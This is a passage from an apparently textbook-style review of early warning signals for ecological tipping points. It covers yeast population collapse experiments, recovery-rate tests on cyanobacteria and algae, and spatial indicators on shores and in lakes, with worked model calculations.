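The coefficient of variation rose sharply in both strains. Chen and colleagues computed it across the replicates on the last day, after removing two populations at a factor of 2,000 that were clearly dying. Including them would have increased the spread, so their removal does not explain the rise. The other two signals, lag-1 autocorrelation and the return time of a single strain, did not increase significantly, although both had when producers lived alone.

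The reason is that the two strains' densities spiral in towards equilibrium after a disturbance, because more producers feed more freeloaders, which then hold the producers back. Chen and colleagues fitted a two-by-two matrix that maps each day's pair of deviations from equilibrium to the next day's. The matrix has a pair of complex eigenvalues of size |λ| and angle θ. Each day the deviation shrinks by the factor |λ| and rotates through the angle θ, so |λ| plays the role of φ and should approach 1 at the tipping point. At a dilution factor of 1,333, they estimated |λ| at 0.83 and θ at 39 degrees, so a full cycle takes about nine days.

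Close to the tipping point, the autocorrelation of either strain approaches |λ| × cos θ. With θ at 39 degrees, it can never exceed 0.78, even when recovery has stopped, whereas variance still grows without limit. This ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues saw no noticeable change in θ, so the autocorrelation should still have risen somewhat as |λ| increased. They mention that samples as small as theirs tend to underestimate autocorrelation, and this may have hidden a modest rise.

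The return time failed for a related reason. A curve fitted to the first days after a disturbance mostly captures the first swing of the cycle, whose speed depends on θ. The slowing appears only in how quickly successive swings die down. Measuring this takes several nine-day cycles, but the experiments lasted only seven to fourteen days, and adding replicates does not make up for their short length.

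Chen and colleagues then estimated |λ| at eight dilution factors from 50 to 1,600, with 30 replicates at each. The estimate increased substantially with dilution, so the two strains together did slow down. At 1,600, a fifth short of the tipping point, it was 0.88, which makes their description of |λ| as approaching 1 just before the collapse somewhat generous. The estimate dropped to 0.80 when they forced every fit to have complex eigenvalues, but they preferred the higher figure because the forced fits could be worse.

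Estimating |λ| also required daily counts of both strains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tracking every interacting species may be impossible in many ecosystems, but they hope that complex ecosystems consist of loosely connected parts, each simple enough to track. They could calculate the coefficient of variation from counts of only one strain, but they did so across about twenty replicate ecosystems.

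## Why the same collapse can give strong or weak warnings

In the yeast experiments described so far, the driver was the dilution factor, which acts like a death rate. Wild populations also lose food and habitat, and an indicator that works under one of these pressures may not work as well under another. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) tested this in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals* by driving the same yeast to the same kind of collapse in two ways.

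In the first experiment, Dai and colleagues kept populations at a dilution factor of 500 for four days and then raised the factor by 10% a day, passing 2,500 on day 21. In the second, they left the dilution factor at 500 and cut the sucrose concentration by 20% a day, from 5% to 0.05% on day 24. Control populations stayed at the starting conditions. They took the tipping point to be the day when density fell below half of the previous day's value. This happened on day 16 in the dilution experiment, at a factor of 1,569, and on day 20 in the sucrose experiment, at 0.11%. Both values agree well with the folds they mapped under constant conditions, at about 1,600 and 0.12%.

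Each day the researchers computed the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation time across 20 replicates, and they used Kendall's tau to summarise the trends. The coefficient of variation showed a highly significant upward trend under both rising dilution (tau = 0.71) and falling sucrose (tau = 0.59). The autocorrelation time showed no significant trend under either (tau = 0.27 and 0.09, respectively). The control populations showed no trend in either indicator.

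Dai and colleagues say both indicators increased before the collapse, but the trend test does not support this for autocorrelation. This may be partly because the dilution factor was raised too quickly. In the 2012 experiment, most of the rise in autocorrelation time came at dilution factors above 1,200. With the dilution factor increasing by 10% a day, the populations went from that level to the tipping point in about three days.

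The difference between tau values of 0.71 and 0.59 is also weak evidence that the drivers differ. Tau measures how consistently an indicator rises, not how much, and each driver was tested in only one run. The drivers changed at different speeds, and the equilibrium moved each day before the populations could reach it.

### Putting two drivers on one scale

*Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* found in simulations that the speed of deterioration can change how detectable the warning signals are. To remove this effect, Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with each population held at one fixed condition, which they regard as an infinitely slow deterioration. They used the 2012 measurements for dilution. For sucrose, they kept populations at nine concentrations from 2% down to 0.16%, with 21 to 53 replicates at each, and mapped the stable and unstable densities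 as before.

Dilution and sucrose concentration are measured on different scales, so nobody can say directly whether a dilution factor of 1,400 is a worse condition than 0.2% sucrose. Dai and colleagues therefore plotted the indicators against resilience, which they measured as the stable population density minus the unstable one. This difference is in cells per microlitre, so it has the same meaning for either driver.

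On this scale, the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation time both still rose more under dilution than under sucrose shortage for the same loss of resilience. Neither the speed of the drivers nor the distance to the fold could explain this difference, so the cause had to be how the yeast responded to each driver.

### Different paths to zero

The explanation uses a graph with resilience on the horizontal axis and stability, the recovery rate, on the vertical axis. A healthy population sits at the top right. Both quantities are zero at a fold, so every driver that leads to a fold moves the population to the bottom left corner, but the path can differ between drivers.

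If the path first drops steeply, the valley floor in the ball-and-valley picture flattens while the ridge stays far away. Fluctuations grow while the population can still survive a large loss, so the warning is strong and comes in time. If the path first runs left, the ridge moves close while the valley stays steep, and the population becomes easy to destroy before its fluctuations change much.

Very close to a fold, both quantities shrink with the square root of the distance to it, so they fall in proportion to each other. Further away, no such rule connects them, so whether they fall together has to be measured.

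In the two-phase model of yeast growth, the strength of the warning depends on what pushes the population toward collapse. With the parameter values in Dai and colleagues' simulations, a population at a dilution factor of 600 and a carrying capacity of 176,000 cells per microlitre has a resilience of 137,600 and a recovery rate of 1.27 per day. Halving the carrying capacity, a rough way to represent less sugar, cuts resilience by 54% but the recovery rate by only 20%. If the dilution factor is raised to 1,065 instead, resilience also falls by 54%, but the recovery rate falls by 75%. Day-to-day autocorrelation rises from 0.28 to 0.36 in the first case and to 0.72 in the second.

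Halving the carrying capacity mainly shrinks the population and hardly changes the unstable density. Heavier dilution both shrinks the population and raises the unstable density, from about 1,300 to 17,700. A real sucrose shortage lowers the carrying capacity but also slows the growth of sparse cultures.

The measured paths followed the same pattern. As resilience fell, populations lost stability faster under dilution than under sucrose shortage. Dai and colleagues then tried a third driver, constant salt concentrations of up to 300 millimolar, whereas the 2012 experiment had used salt as a one-day shock. The path for salt lay between the other two, and so did the rise in the coefficient of variation.

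That agreement is encouraging, but three drivers would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The coefficient of variation is a better test than autocorrelation, which is almost bound to agree with the recovery rate. The recovery rate comes from the slope of each day's density against the previous day's, and autocorrelation measures nearly the same thing.

The path to collapse matters because real populations often die out before they reach the fold. A single rare, large shock kills a population with low resilience. Many small shocks can also add up to extinction, and the risk then depends on the height of the ridge above the valley floor, which scales with stability times the square of resilience. Dai and colleagues argue that dilution gives the stronger warning in both cases because it reduces stability more for the same increase in risk.

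### When two drivers change together

A more serious failure is possible if one pressure grows while another eases. Dai and colleagues give the example of a wildlife population that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of the animals. They simulated the yeast equivalent by lowering the carrying capacity and the dilution factor together. Solving their model at the beginning, middle and end of this path gives the following values, with densities in cells per microlitre:

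| Dilution factor | Carrying capacity | Stable density | Resilience | Share that must die to cause collapse | Recovery rate (per day) | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 176,000 | 92,000 | 79,500 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 114,400 | 70,000 | 65,400 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 600 | 52,800 | 35,300 | 33,900 | 96% | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Resilience falls by 57% while recovery becomes almost twice as fast. The faster recovery would lower the autocorrelation, misleadingly suggesting that the population was getting safer. The coefficient of variation would fall by 14% if the daily shocks were a fixed percentage of the population. It would more than double if they were a fixed number of cells, but only because the mean has dropped.

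The simple model from the first section, where resilience is b − a and the recovery rate is γ(b − a), shows why this can happen. A driver that only brings b closer to a lowers both. But if a second driver doubles γ while b − a shrinks by a quarter, the recovery rate rises by half. More generally, on a map with one driver on each axis, wherever lines of equal resilience cross lines of equal recovery rate, some combination of changes lowers one quantity and raises the other. Near the fold the lines are almost parallel, so the problem arises mainly farther away, where a warning would be most useful.

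Dai and colleagues did not drive a living population along such a path, but they found pairs of measured conditions in which one population had more resilience and less stability than the other, so the trade-off exists in real yeast. They add that even a single driver could in principle lower resilience without lowering stability, although none of theirs did.

The danger in the simulated example depends on the kind of shock. Removing 50,000 cells per microlitre would destroy the population at the end of the path but not at the start. A shock that kills 90% of the cells would destroy only the starting population. The final state is also further from the fold in either driver. To cause a collapse there, the dilution factor would have to rise by 44%, compared with 17% at the start, or the carrying capacity would have to fall by 78%, compared with 46%. The falling autocorrelation is therefore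 correct for proportional shocks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the stable to the unstable density may be the better measure of resilience when disturbances scale with the population, but they base their argument that the signal is misleading on the difference between the two densities.

*Ecosystems are showing symptoms of resilience loss* (2021) links slower recovery to a shallower basin of attraction (the set of states from which a system returns to its equilibrium) and faster recovery to a narrower one. Faster recovery can therefore mean either a narrowing basin or a real improvement, and an analyst needs other evidence to tell which.

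### How far "generic" reaches

Dai and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation in their yeast populations rose under every driver they tested separately, which supports calling these indicators generic in one sense. However, the results do not justify inferring a specific amount of remaining resilience from an indicator's value.

Suppose a manager tests the model yeast under rising dilution, starting from a dilution factor of 600, and sets an alarm at an autocorrelation of 0.5. The alarm goes off with 75% of the original resilience left. If the carrying capacity falls instead, the same alarm goes off with only 17% left. Yet in both cases a shock at that point would have to kill 94% of the cells to cause a collapse, so for proportional shocks, the threshold set under rising dilution also works when the carrying capacity falls.

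Axelrod, Sanchez and Gore (2015), in *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, measured a loss of resilience that came without warning. They used yeast cells carrying two genes that shut each other down, so each cell glows either green or red and its descendants normally keep its colour. They varied the dose of ATc, a chemical that weakens one side of this switch. At 2 nanograms of ATc per millilitre, a day of heat, salt, ethanol or glucose turned few or no green cells red. At 8 nanograms, the same shocks turned nearly all of them red, although only about 0.5% changed colour without a shock. Over this range, neither the average brightness of the green cells nor its coefficient of variation changed noticeably.

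This spread differs from the spread among replicate populations because it also includes random variation in how strongly each cell expresses its genes. Axelrod and colleagues inferred stability from it instead of measuring recovery time, so the recovery rate may have held steady, or it may have fallen without affecting the spread. Their experiment also shows that resilience depends on the direction in which a shock pushes the cells. The same four shocks did not make red cells more likely to switch near their own tipping point, and heat, salt and ethanol made them redder.

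Simulations of other systems give similar mismatches. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) analyses a predator-prey model in which the driver is the density below which the prey cannot sustain themselves. The two species begin to cycle when the driver reaches 0.398 and stop coexisting when it reaches 0.423. The typical time to return from a disturbance rises until the cycling begins and then drops abruptly, so recovery is faster just before coexistence ends than it was earlier. The size of the basin is also an unreliable warning here, because it is still well above zero when the collapse comes. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) reports a case from an ocean circulation model in which an inflow of fresh water greatly shrinks the basin, while the return rate shows no clear trend.

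The choice of driver also matters in simulated networks. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* found that the coefficient of variation performed remarkably well when external stress changed, but did so in only some of the simulations where a different parameter changed. Even so, *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), which applies the indicators to engineered systems, treats critical slowing down as a generic proxy for the region from which a system can return safely.

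Before applying a result from one driver to another, an experimenter would therefore have to measure recovery rate and resilience at several levels of the new driver, using small disturbances of known size for recovery rate and larger ones for resilience. The other drivers should be set at the levels expected in the field, and if they are likely to change too, the experiment has to include the likely combinations of levels. The measure of resilience also has to match the shocks that threaten the population, whether they remove a fixed number of individuals or a fixed share.

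This is rarely possible in a lake or a fishery. Dai and colleagues suggest that a rough model may be enough to find the shape of the path. In their simulations, lowering either the carrying capacity or the growth rate of sparse cultures reproduced the difference between sucrose and dilution, although neither change describes sucrose shortage exactly.

A simpler precaution is to watch several quantities and take conflicting signals seriously, as *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) recommends. On the simulated path with two drivers, the autocorrelation fell steadily, but so did the population, by more than 60%, so a manager who also counted the cells would have known something was wrong.

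## Disturbing the system on purpose and timing its recovery

Variance and autocorrelation reflect the recovery rate only indirectly, through uncontrolled random shocks. An experimenter can measure the rate directly by removing a small, known share of a population and fitting an exponential curve to the shrinking gap between the population and its equilibrium. If the population is 10% below equilibrium right after the removal and 5% below it four days later, the recovery rate is ln(10/5)/4, or 0.17 per day.

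This calculation does not use the size of the everyday shocks, so a change in the weather does not bias the result as it can bias the variance. Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, therefore consider this the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down. The shocks still add error to each measurement. If they put the later deficit anywhere between 3% and 7%, the estimated rate could range from 0.30 down to 0.09 per day. The experimenter can reduce this error by repeating the test or removing a larger share, but a large enough removal will itself cause the collapse, as one day of salt did in the yeast experiments.

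### Cyanobacteria under too much light

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested the approach on cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae. These need light, but too much damages their photosynthetic machinery and slows their growth. Cells in a dense culture protect one another by shading. Above a critical light level, the shade is no longer enough and the culture thins, which lets in more light and causes further thinning until the culture collapses.

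Over a large range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as it neared the critical light level. The autocorrelation of its small fluctuations also rose. According to *Network resilience* (2020), a review, Veraart and colleagues compared this rise with 1,000 artificial records that contained only uncorrelated, normally distributed measurement error. That comparison can't exclude a slow drift in a lamp or a sensor, which would also raise the autocorrelation. The timed recoveries are stronger evidence because drift alone would not make a population recover more slowly from a known disturbance.

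Veraart and colleagues concluded that random variation makes the timing of a collapse unpredictable. They proposed using the indicators to rank systems broadly from resilient to fragile.

Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, describe the shading mechanism with a simple model of a vessel 5 cm across, lit from one side. Light fades exponentially on its way through the vessel, and fades faster when there are more cells. The cells grow at up to 0.49 per day, at a light level of 150 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, and the culture loses biomass at 0.4 per day. Unshaded cells can make up for that loss only at light levels between about 62 and 365. Above 365 a culture has to be dense to survive, and above about 1,050 no density gives enough shade. Solving the model at constant light gives these values:

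| Light level | Recovery rate (per day) | Days for a small disturbance to halve | Loss needed to cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.192 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 600 | 0.172 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 800 | 0.132 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 12 | 21% |
| 1,050 (fold) | 0 | no recovery | none |

The recovery rate in this model equals the loss rate minus the growth rate of the cells on the darkest side of the vessel. At moderate light those cells barely grow, so losing some biomass lets more useful light through and the culture regrows quickly. Near the fold those cells already get enough light for their growth to match their losses, so thinning the culture no longer helps it regrow.

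All these rates assume that the culture has settled. In a simulation, Van der Bolt and van Nes raised the light steadily from 100 to 800, well short of the fold. The culture survived when the light rose by 48 units a day and collapsed when it rose by slightly more than 50. A culture settled at 100 has a biomass of 6.2 grams per cubic metre, but at 800 it needs more than about 11.6 to survive, so it has to grow before the light gets too strong. Recovery tests at constant light would not reveal this danger. Passive statistics such as variance and autocorrelation may not reveal it either. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) found that both rose in one simulated system with this kind of collapse, whether or not the system collapsed.

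### Cells that change during the test

*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (Faassen, Veraart and colleagues, 2015), a later experiment on light-stressed cyanobacteria, found that the population's recovery lagged when conditions improved, as expected with two alternative stable states. But the cells also adapted physiologically to the strong light, and the population did not follow the course that theory had predicted and avoided extinction.

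Adaptation of this kind moves the tipping point while the experimenter is approaching it. If the cells in van der Bolt and van Nes's model adapted to grow best at a light level of 180 instead of 150, the fold would move from about 1,050 to about 1,480, and the recovery rate at 800 would rise from 0.13 to 0.18 per day. A warning based on the earlier recoveries would then look like a false alarm, although it was correct for the cells before they adapted. Repeating the test would reveal the change, so adaptation is a reason to keep measuring. Faassen and colleagues add that slowness can also hide a system's true state, because a culture in very slow decline is easy to mistake for a stable one.

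The disturbances can also change the cells. *Frequency and amplitude dependent population dynamics during cycles of feast and famine* (2016) reports that bacteria in a continuously flushed vessel regrew faster after a washout when washouts were more frequent. The difference appeared by the second washout, and the researchers attributed it to a change in the cells' physiology rather than to spreading mutations. Frequent testing would therefore make such a population more stable than it was before. Disturbing each replicate only once would avoid this but require many more replicates.

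Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, grew the green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* at five temperatures from 15 to 35°C, with three cultures at each. They disturbed every culture roughly once a week by replacing about 40% of it with fresh medium. The populations at 30 and 35°C died out. The cultures at 25°C survived, but they recovered more slowly than those at 20°C, which grew best, and their autocorrelation and coefficient of variation were higher.

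The agreement between the three indicators is weaker evidence than it seems. Jarvis and colleagues computed all three from the same disturbed records, so the autocorrelation and coefficient of variation did not come from undisturbed populations. Only one of the five temperatures lay between the optimum and the lethal range, and they acknowledge that establishing critical slowing down requires more temperatures there. Their measure of recovery, the average rise in log abundance between disturbances, also has a ceiling. A culture that exactly regains its old density within a week scores ln(1/0.6)/7, or 0.073 per day, whether it took two days or seven.

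### From two recovery rates to a threshold

Recovery rates measured at different levels of the driver can also be used to forecast the threshold, the level where the rate would reach zero. For example, an experimenter might measure a rate of 0.172 per day in the model cyanobacteria at a light level of 600, and 0.132 at 800. The rate has fallen by 0.040 over 200 units of light, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero after another 0.132/0.040 × 200 = 660 units, at 1,460, but the real threshold is about 1,050.

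The straight line overshoots because the recovery rate near a fold falls with the square root of the remaining distance. *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) finds the matching inverse-square-root rule for recovery time in simulations of an evolutionary model. Squaring the rates corrects for the square root, and a line through the squared values, 0.0296 and 0.0174, reaches zero just under 1,090.

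This forecast is good only because the rates are exact. If each one is wrong by some percentage, the worst combinations of errors give these ranges for the squared method:

| Light levels tested | Largest error in each rate | Forecast threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 800 | 10% | 930 to 2,260 |
| 600 and 800 | 5% | 990 to 1,310 |
| 800 and 1,000 | 10% | 1,030 to 1,080 |

The forecast is so sensitive because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers. Halving the error takes about four times as many replicates. Testing closer to the threshold improves the forecast far more than adding replicates does. But at a light level of 1,000, a 21% loss destroys the culture, so a 40% removal like the one Jarvis and colleagues used would kill it.

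Ghadami and colleagues, who rebuilt the yeast system in Michigan, avoided the square-root problem by using larger disturbances. They started populations at random densities below the stable one and measured how fast each grew at every density as it recovered. They calculated the growth rate at a given day's density as half the logarithm of the ratio of the next day's density to the previous day's. For each density, they then plotted growth rate against dilution factor and extrapolated to the dilution factor at which growth would be zero. A population with that density and dilution factor would be at equilibrium, either stable or unstable. Repeating this for all densities forecasts the whole bifurcation diagram, and the fold is at the highest dilution factor on it.

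The standard form of the fold makes it clear why a straight line is reasonable here:

dx/dt = m − x²

where m is the distance to the tipping point. Small disturbances around the equilibrium at √m decay at the rate 2√m, which curves as m shrinks. At any fixed x, however, the speed dx/dt changes in a straight line with m.

Ghadami and colleagues ran six to ten experiments at each dilution factor, each with seven replicates. They correctly forecast an abrupt collapse, and their forecast threshold of 1,582 is 5% above the 1,505 of their fitted model. A manager would care more about the distance left before the collapse. At a dilution factor of 1,300, the higher of the two they used, that distance was 205 by the fitted model and 282 by the forecast, an overestimate of 38%. The fitted model is itself uncertain, and direct observation places the fold only between 1,400 and 1,600, so the forecast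 could be almost exact or as much as 182 too high.

They also approached the fold from the other side, where every population dies out. Populations declined more slowly at a dilution factor of 1,600 than at 1,800, and this slowing gave a forecast that survival would become possible at 1,547. The two forecasts differ by 35, which is encouraging for a method that uses no model of yeast growth.

The method requires measurements close enough to the fold for the slowing to be visible, and dynamics that change smoothly with the driver. Larger disturbances make the method less sensitive to noise and reveal more of the bifurcation diagram, but Ghadami and colleagues warn that one that is too large can push the population into the other state.

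### Clearing one spot instead of thinning the whole

Because nobody can remove a tenth of the plants from an entire large lake, van de Leemput and colleagues used simulations to test whether completely clearing a small area could serve as a substitute. Their model vegetation grows logistically, loses biomass to harvesting, and collapses at a harvest rate of about 2.6. They simulated it in a continuous landscape of 100 by 100 metres and in a network of 100 connected patches, cleared 1% or 5% of the area, and timed the regrowth.

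Regrowth slowed smoothly as the harvest rate rose, but not because of critical slowing down. A cleared area has already crossed the threshold into the bare state and would stay there if it were isolated. It recovers only because plants spread in from its surroundings, and heavily harvested surroundings supply fewer plants. The recovery time therefore depends on dispersal and the size of the clearing as well as the state of the whole landscape.

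Some clearings never recovered. In the continuous landscape, a clearing could expand until all the vegetation collapsed, even at a harvest rate below the fold. This becomes possible beyond the Maxwell point, the harvest rate at which the two states are equally stable and a boundary between them doesn't move. In this model the Maxwell point is about 2.35, so between 2.35 and 2.6 a large enough clearing destroys vegetation that would survive a light, uniform thinning. When plants dispersed slowly, clearing just 1% of the landscape was sometimes enough. In the patchy landscape, a cleared patch could also stay bare without affecting the rest.

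In every scenario, regrowth slowed before the harvest rate reached the level at which that particular clearing would stop healing. The test is therefore more informative about damage of the size and kind the experimenter inflicts than about the distance to the fold.

Real landscapes are also uneven. When van de Leemput and colleagues varied the growth rate from place to place and cleared spots at random, recovery still slowed on average, but individual clearings differed widely. Correcting for the size of each clearing, or for the number of patches connected to it, removed some of this variation. A manager would therefore need many clearings and some knowledge of dispersal. Wildfires and disease outbreaks could provide more cases if their sizes are known. Local biology can also interfere, as when swans gather in cleared patches of seagrass and keep them from growing back.

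In a well-mixed system such as a stirred culture, local damage spreads out almost immediately, so it makes more sense to measure the whole population. In the simulations with slow mixing, damage also reached further into the surrounding vegetation as the harvest rate rose, so it may be worth measuring how far the damage spreads as well as how long it lasts.

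## Warning signals in space

A record must cover many recovery times to show slow recovery, and a system near its tipping point may not last that long. Surveying many places at once is quicker. A hundred separate ponds deteriorating in the same way would give an ensemble statistic in one day, as Drake and Griffen's thirty water flea populations did. But in most landscapes, fish, seeds and water move between neighbouring places, so these places share gains and losses, which changes what a snapshot can show.

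### Yeast populations in a row

In 2013, Dai, Korolev and Gore linked yeast populations in a row by moving a fixed share of each population into its neighbours every day. As heavier dilution brought the linked populations closer to collapse, the size and autocorrelation of their fluctuations rose, but less than in isolated populations. The researchers suggested that movement between populations was evening out local differences.

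Extending the autoregressive model from the first section to a long row of patches shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of each population leaves every day, a quarter to each side. Then:

next y = φ × (½ present y + ¼ left neighbour's y + ¼ right neighbour's y) + shock

A patch that happens to be low receives more than it sends out, so its deviation shrinks even when φ is close to 1. In a very long row, the variance of each patch works out as:

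V = (σ²/2) × [1/√(1 − φ) + 1/√(1 + φ)]

The variance of an isolated population is σ²/(1 − φ²). Close to the tipping point, reducing 1 − φ to a quarter of its value quadruples this variance but only doubles that of a linked population.

Dai and colleagues also tested an indicator that does not depend on random fluctuations. At one end of the row they put a bad patch, where conditions were too harsh for yeast to persist without immigrants. Neighbouring populations lose yeast to this patch, so density is low beside it and rises with distance. The recovery length, the spatial counterpart of the recovery time, is the distance over which the connected populations return to normal density.

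The row model gives the recovery length too. Once the populations have settled, each patch has the same fraction s of the deficit of the patch before it. Substituting this into the equation above, without the shock, gives:

s + 1/s = 4/φ − 2

The recovery length is then −1/ln s patches, just as the autocorrelation time is −1/ln φ days. Using the values of φ from the two-phase yeast model gives these results:

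| Dilution factor | Variance, isolated | Variance, linked | Autocorrelation, isolated | Autocorrelation, linked | Recovery length (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.03σ² | 1.01σ² | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1,400 | 1.33σ² | 1.12σ² | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 1,700 | 2.46σ² | 1.42σ² | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

The variance of the linked populations rises by only 40%, while the recovery length almost triples. In the experiment, too, the recovery length increased substantially before the collapse, and Dai and colleagues suggested that it could be the better warning signal for connected populations. An experimenter can also measure it more precisely by averaging several days of counts, because the dip in density beside the bad patch stays in place. Averaging would remove the fluctuations that variance measures.

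The row model assumes small deviations, but this assumption fails right beside the bad patch, where most of the population is missing. Damage that severe can spread by itself beyond the Maxwell point, as the clearings did in the simulations by van de Leemput and colleagues. In a continuous landscape, the recovery length would grow without limit at the Maxwell point. Its growth would then be a warning that damage is about to spread, which may be what a manager most needs to know, but the recovery length would not measure the distance to the fold.

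### When a snapshot works better than a record

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, simulated a ring of ten linked points approaching a fold. They compared variance and autocorrelation computed across the ring with the same statistics computed over time from the ring's average. They varied the strength of the links and the speed of the driver, expressing the driver's speed as the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the driver changes.

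With no links, the spatial statistics could still distinguish approaching collapses from stable runs when this ratio was close to 1. The temporal statistics stopped working at about 0.1, even with the best window length for each case. They use a rolling window, which mixes recent data with data from when the system was more stable, while the spatial statistics use a snapshot of the present. But the spatial statistics became useless once the links were strong enough to keep fluctuations similar across the whole ring. Link strength did not affect the temporal statistics.

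The linear version of their model explains why. A wave-like deviation that fits k times around the ring recovers at a rate proportional to:

λ + Dk²

where D is the strength of the links. Only the wave with k = 0, in which the whole ring rises and falls together, slows to a complete stop as λ goes to zero. Spatial variance cannot detect this wave, because the calculation subtracts the ring's average first. The longest wave it can detect has k = 1. If λ falls from 2 to 0.2 and D is 0.01, that wave's rate falls from 2.01 to 0.21, which is easy to see. If D is 100, the rate falls from 102 to 100.2.

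In this model, fluctuations resemble one another over a distance of √(D/λ), called the correlation length. A small lasting disturbance fades over the same distance, so the correlation length is also the recovery length. This distance grows as λ falls, which makes recovery length a useful warning signal. But the landscape then contains fewer independent areas to compare, which makes spatial variance a weaker signal.

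The formula also suggests that slower recovery in a linked system should show up mainly as a shift in variation towards long waves, because movement quickly smooths out differences between neighbours but hardly affects broad patterns. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, a framework for real landscapes, measures this shift with the spectral density ratio, which is the variation in the lowest fifth of spatial frequencies divided by that in the highest fifth.

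Clarke and colleagues also ran simulations in which the driver moved away from the fold, so any alarm was false. The spatial statistics gave fewer false alarms than the temporal ones, but all these simulations used the same conditions at every point. On a real shore some spots are always better than others, and Clarke and colleagues warn that an analyst may have to subtract this fixed pattern first. They add that if the driver changes more in some places than in others, spatial variability will change for reasons unrelated to stability.

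### Turf invading a thinned canopy

In 2017 Luca Rindi at the University of Pisa led a team, including Dai and Gore, that measured recovery length on a rocky shore. Seaweeds of the genus *Cystoseira* form a canopy there that shelters many other species. Low, thread-like algae called turf can take over if the canopy is lost. The team thinned the canopy to different degrees and measured how far turf spread into each thinned area. Turf spread further where less canopy remained, so recovery length increased towards the tipping point, as it had in the yeast.

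Like the yeast experiments with constant dilution factors, this test compared places in different conditions rather than following one place as it got worse. Turf might also spread further into a thinner canopy because there is less shade, even on a shore with no tipping point. The test therefore supports recovery length as a measure of how well a canopy resists turf, but it cannot by itself show that a sudden collapse is coming.

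*Guidelines for early warning indicators of regime shifts* turns the method into a protocol for managers of marine reserves. Managers lay at least five 1.5-metre transects inwards from the edge of the canopy and survey them each summer, when turf is at its peak. The recovery length is the distance at which turf cover drops to half its value just outside the canopy. If turf covers 80% of the rock outside, 45% at 50 centimetres in and 35% at 75 centimetres, the recovery length is about 62 centimetres. The protocol recommends a small thinning experiment before relying on the indicator at a new site. It does not specify a recovery length at which managers should act, and its transects cannot measure lengths over 1.5 metres.

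The Pisa group then tested the other spatial statistics. In a two-year experiment, Rindi, Dal Bello and Benedetti-Cecchi (2018), in *Experimental evidence of spatial signatures of approaching regime shifts in macroalgal canopies*, removed between 0 and 100% of the seaweed canopy along transects. The tipping point was a canopy loss of about 75%. Rindi, Mintrone and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial signatures of an approaching regime shift in Posidonia oceanica meadows*, thinned a seagrass meadow over the same range, next to areas where turf had replaced dead seagrass.

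Recovery length in the seagrass rose in a straight line as the canopy thinned, which makes it easy to use as a gauge. Near a fold, however, the linear theory predicts a curve. The recovery rate λ falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the fold, so the recovery length √(D/λ) should rise by only 19% over the first half of the approach and then ever more steeply. Because the observed rise did not steepen, a manager could not tell from its shape that the threshold was close.

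### Minnows and cyanobacteria in Peter Lake

Peter Lake, an experimental lake in northern Michigan, provided two tests of spatial statistics in open water. After ecologists had added predatory bass to the lake, the first test used minnow catches from 30 traps around the shore to track how the small fish responded. *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior* (Cline, Seekell and colleagues, 2012) reports that prey fish declined by more than 80% and that the catches gave warning more than a year before the transition. The catches became patchy as the predators increased.

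Part of this patchiness came from fish hiding. The experimenters expected the bass to drive minnows from open water into refuges near the shore, and Cline and colleagues attribute the signals to this behaviour as well as to the falling numbers. Suppose the 30 traps catch an average of 10 minnows each. If the fish are scattered at random, the variance among traps is about 10. If the same 300 fish crowd into five traps, the variance is about 500, even though the population's recovery rate has not changed. Falling numbers alone would lower the variance of randomly scattered fish. The rise therefore reflects a real change in how the fish were distributed. It was useful as a warning, but it is weak evidence of critical slowing down.

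In the second test, reported in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues added nutrients to Peter Lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria. They mapped the cyanobacteria from a moving boat that passed surface water through its sensors. According to LTER, the US network for long-term ecological research, they mapped the entire surface of both Peter Lake and neighbouring Paul Lake, which received no nutrients. Before the bloom, the cyanobacteria in Peter Lake became patchier, with more frequent extreme local peaks. They could not discern such changes in Paul Lake.

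The result is somewhat surprising, because mixing connects different parts of a lake, and strong connections should remove a spatial signal. Butitta and colleagues acknowledge that mixing could have masked biological patterns. Wind can also create patches by pushing floating cyanobacteria together. Paul Lake has nearly the same weather, so it is a good control for the wind itself, but without added nutrients it had no growing bloom for the wind to gather.

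Growth also raises the standard deviation directly. If the concentration doubles everywhere, the standard deviation doubles even though the pattern is the same. This doubling does not change skewness, spatial autocorrelation, or the index that Butitta and colleagues introduced to describe how heavy the tail of extreme values is. These three measures are therefore better evidence that the pattern itself had changed.

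### Which statistics moved as predicted

The four experiments gave these results for the spatial statistics. A dash means that the statistic is not among the main findings.

| Statistic | Minnows | Cyanobacteria | Seaweed canopy | Seagrass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance or standard deviation | gave warning | rose | rose | no useful signal |
| Correlation between nearby points | gave warning | rose | did not rise | no useful signal |
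| Skewness | gave warning | rose | rose | fell |
| Shift to long waves | strongest warning | – | rose | no useful signal |

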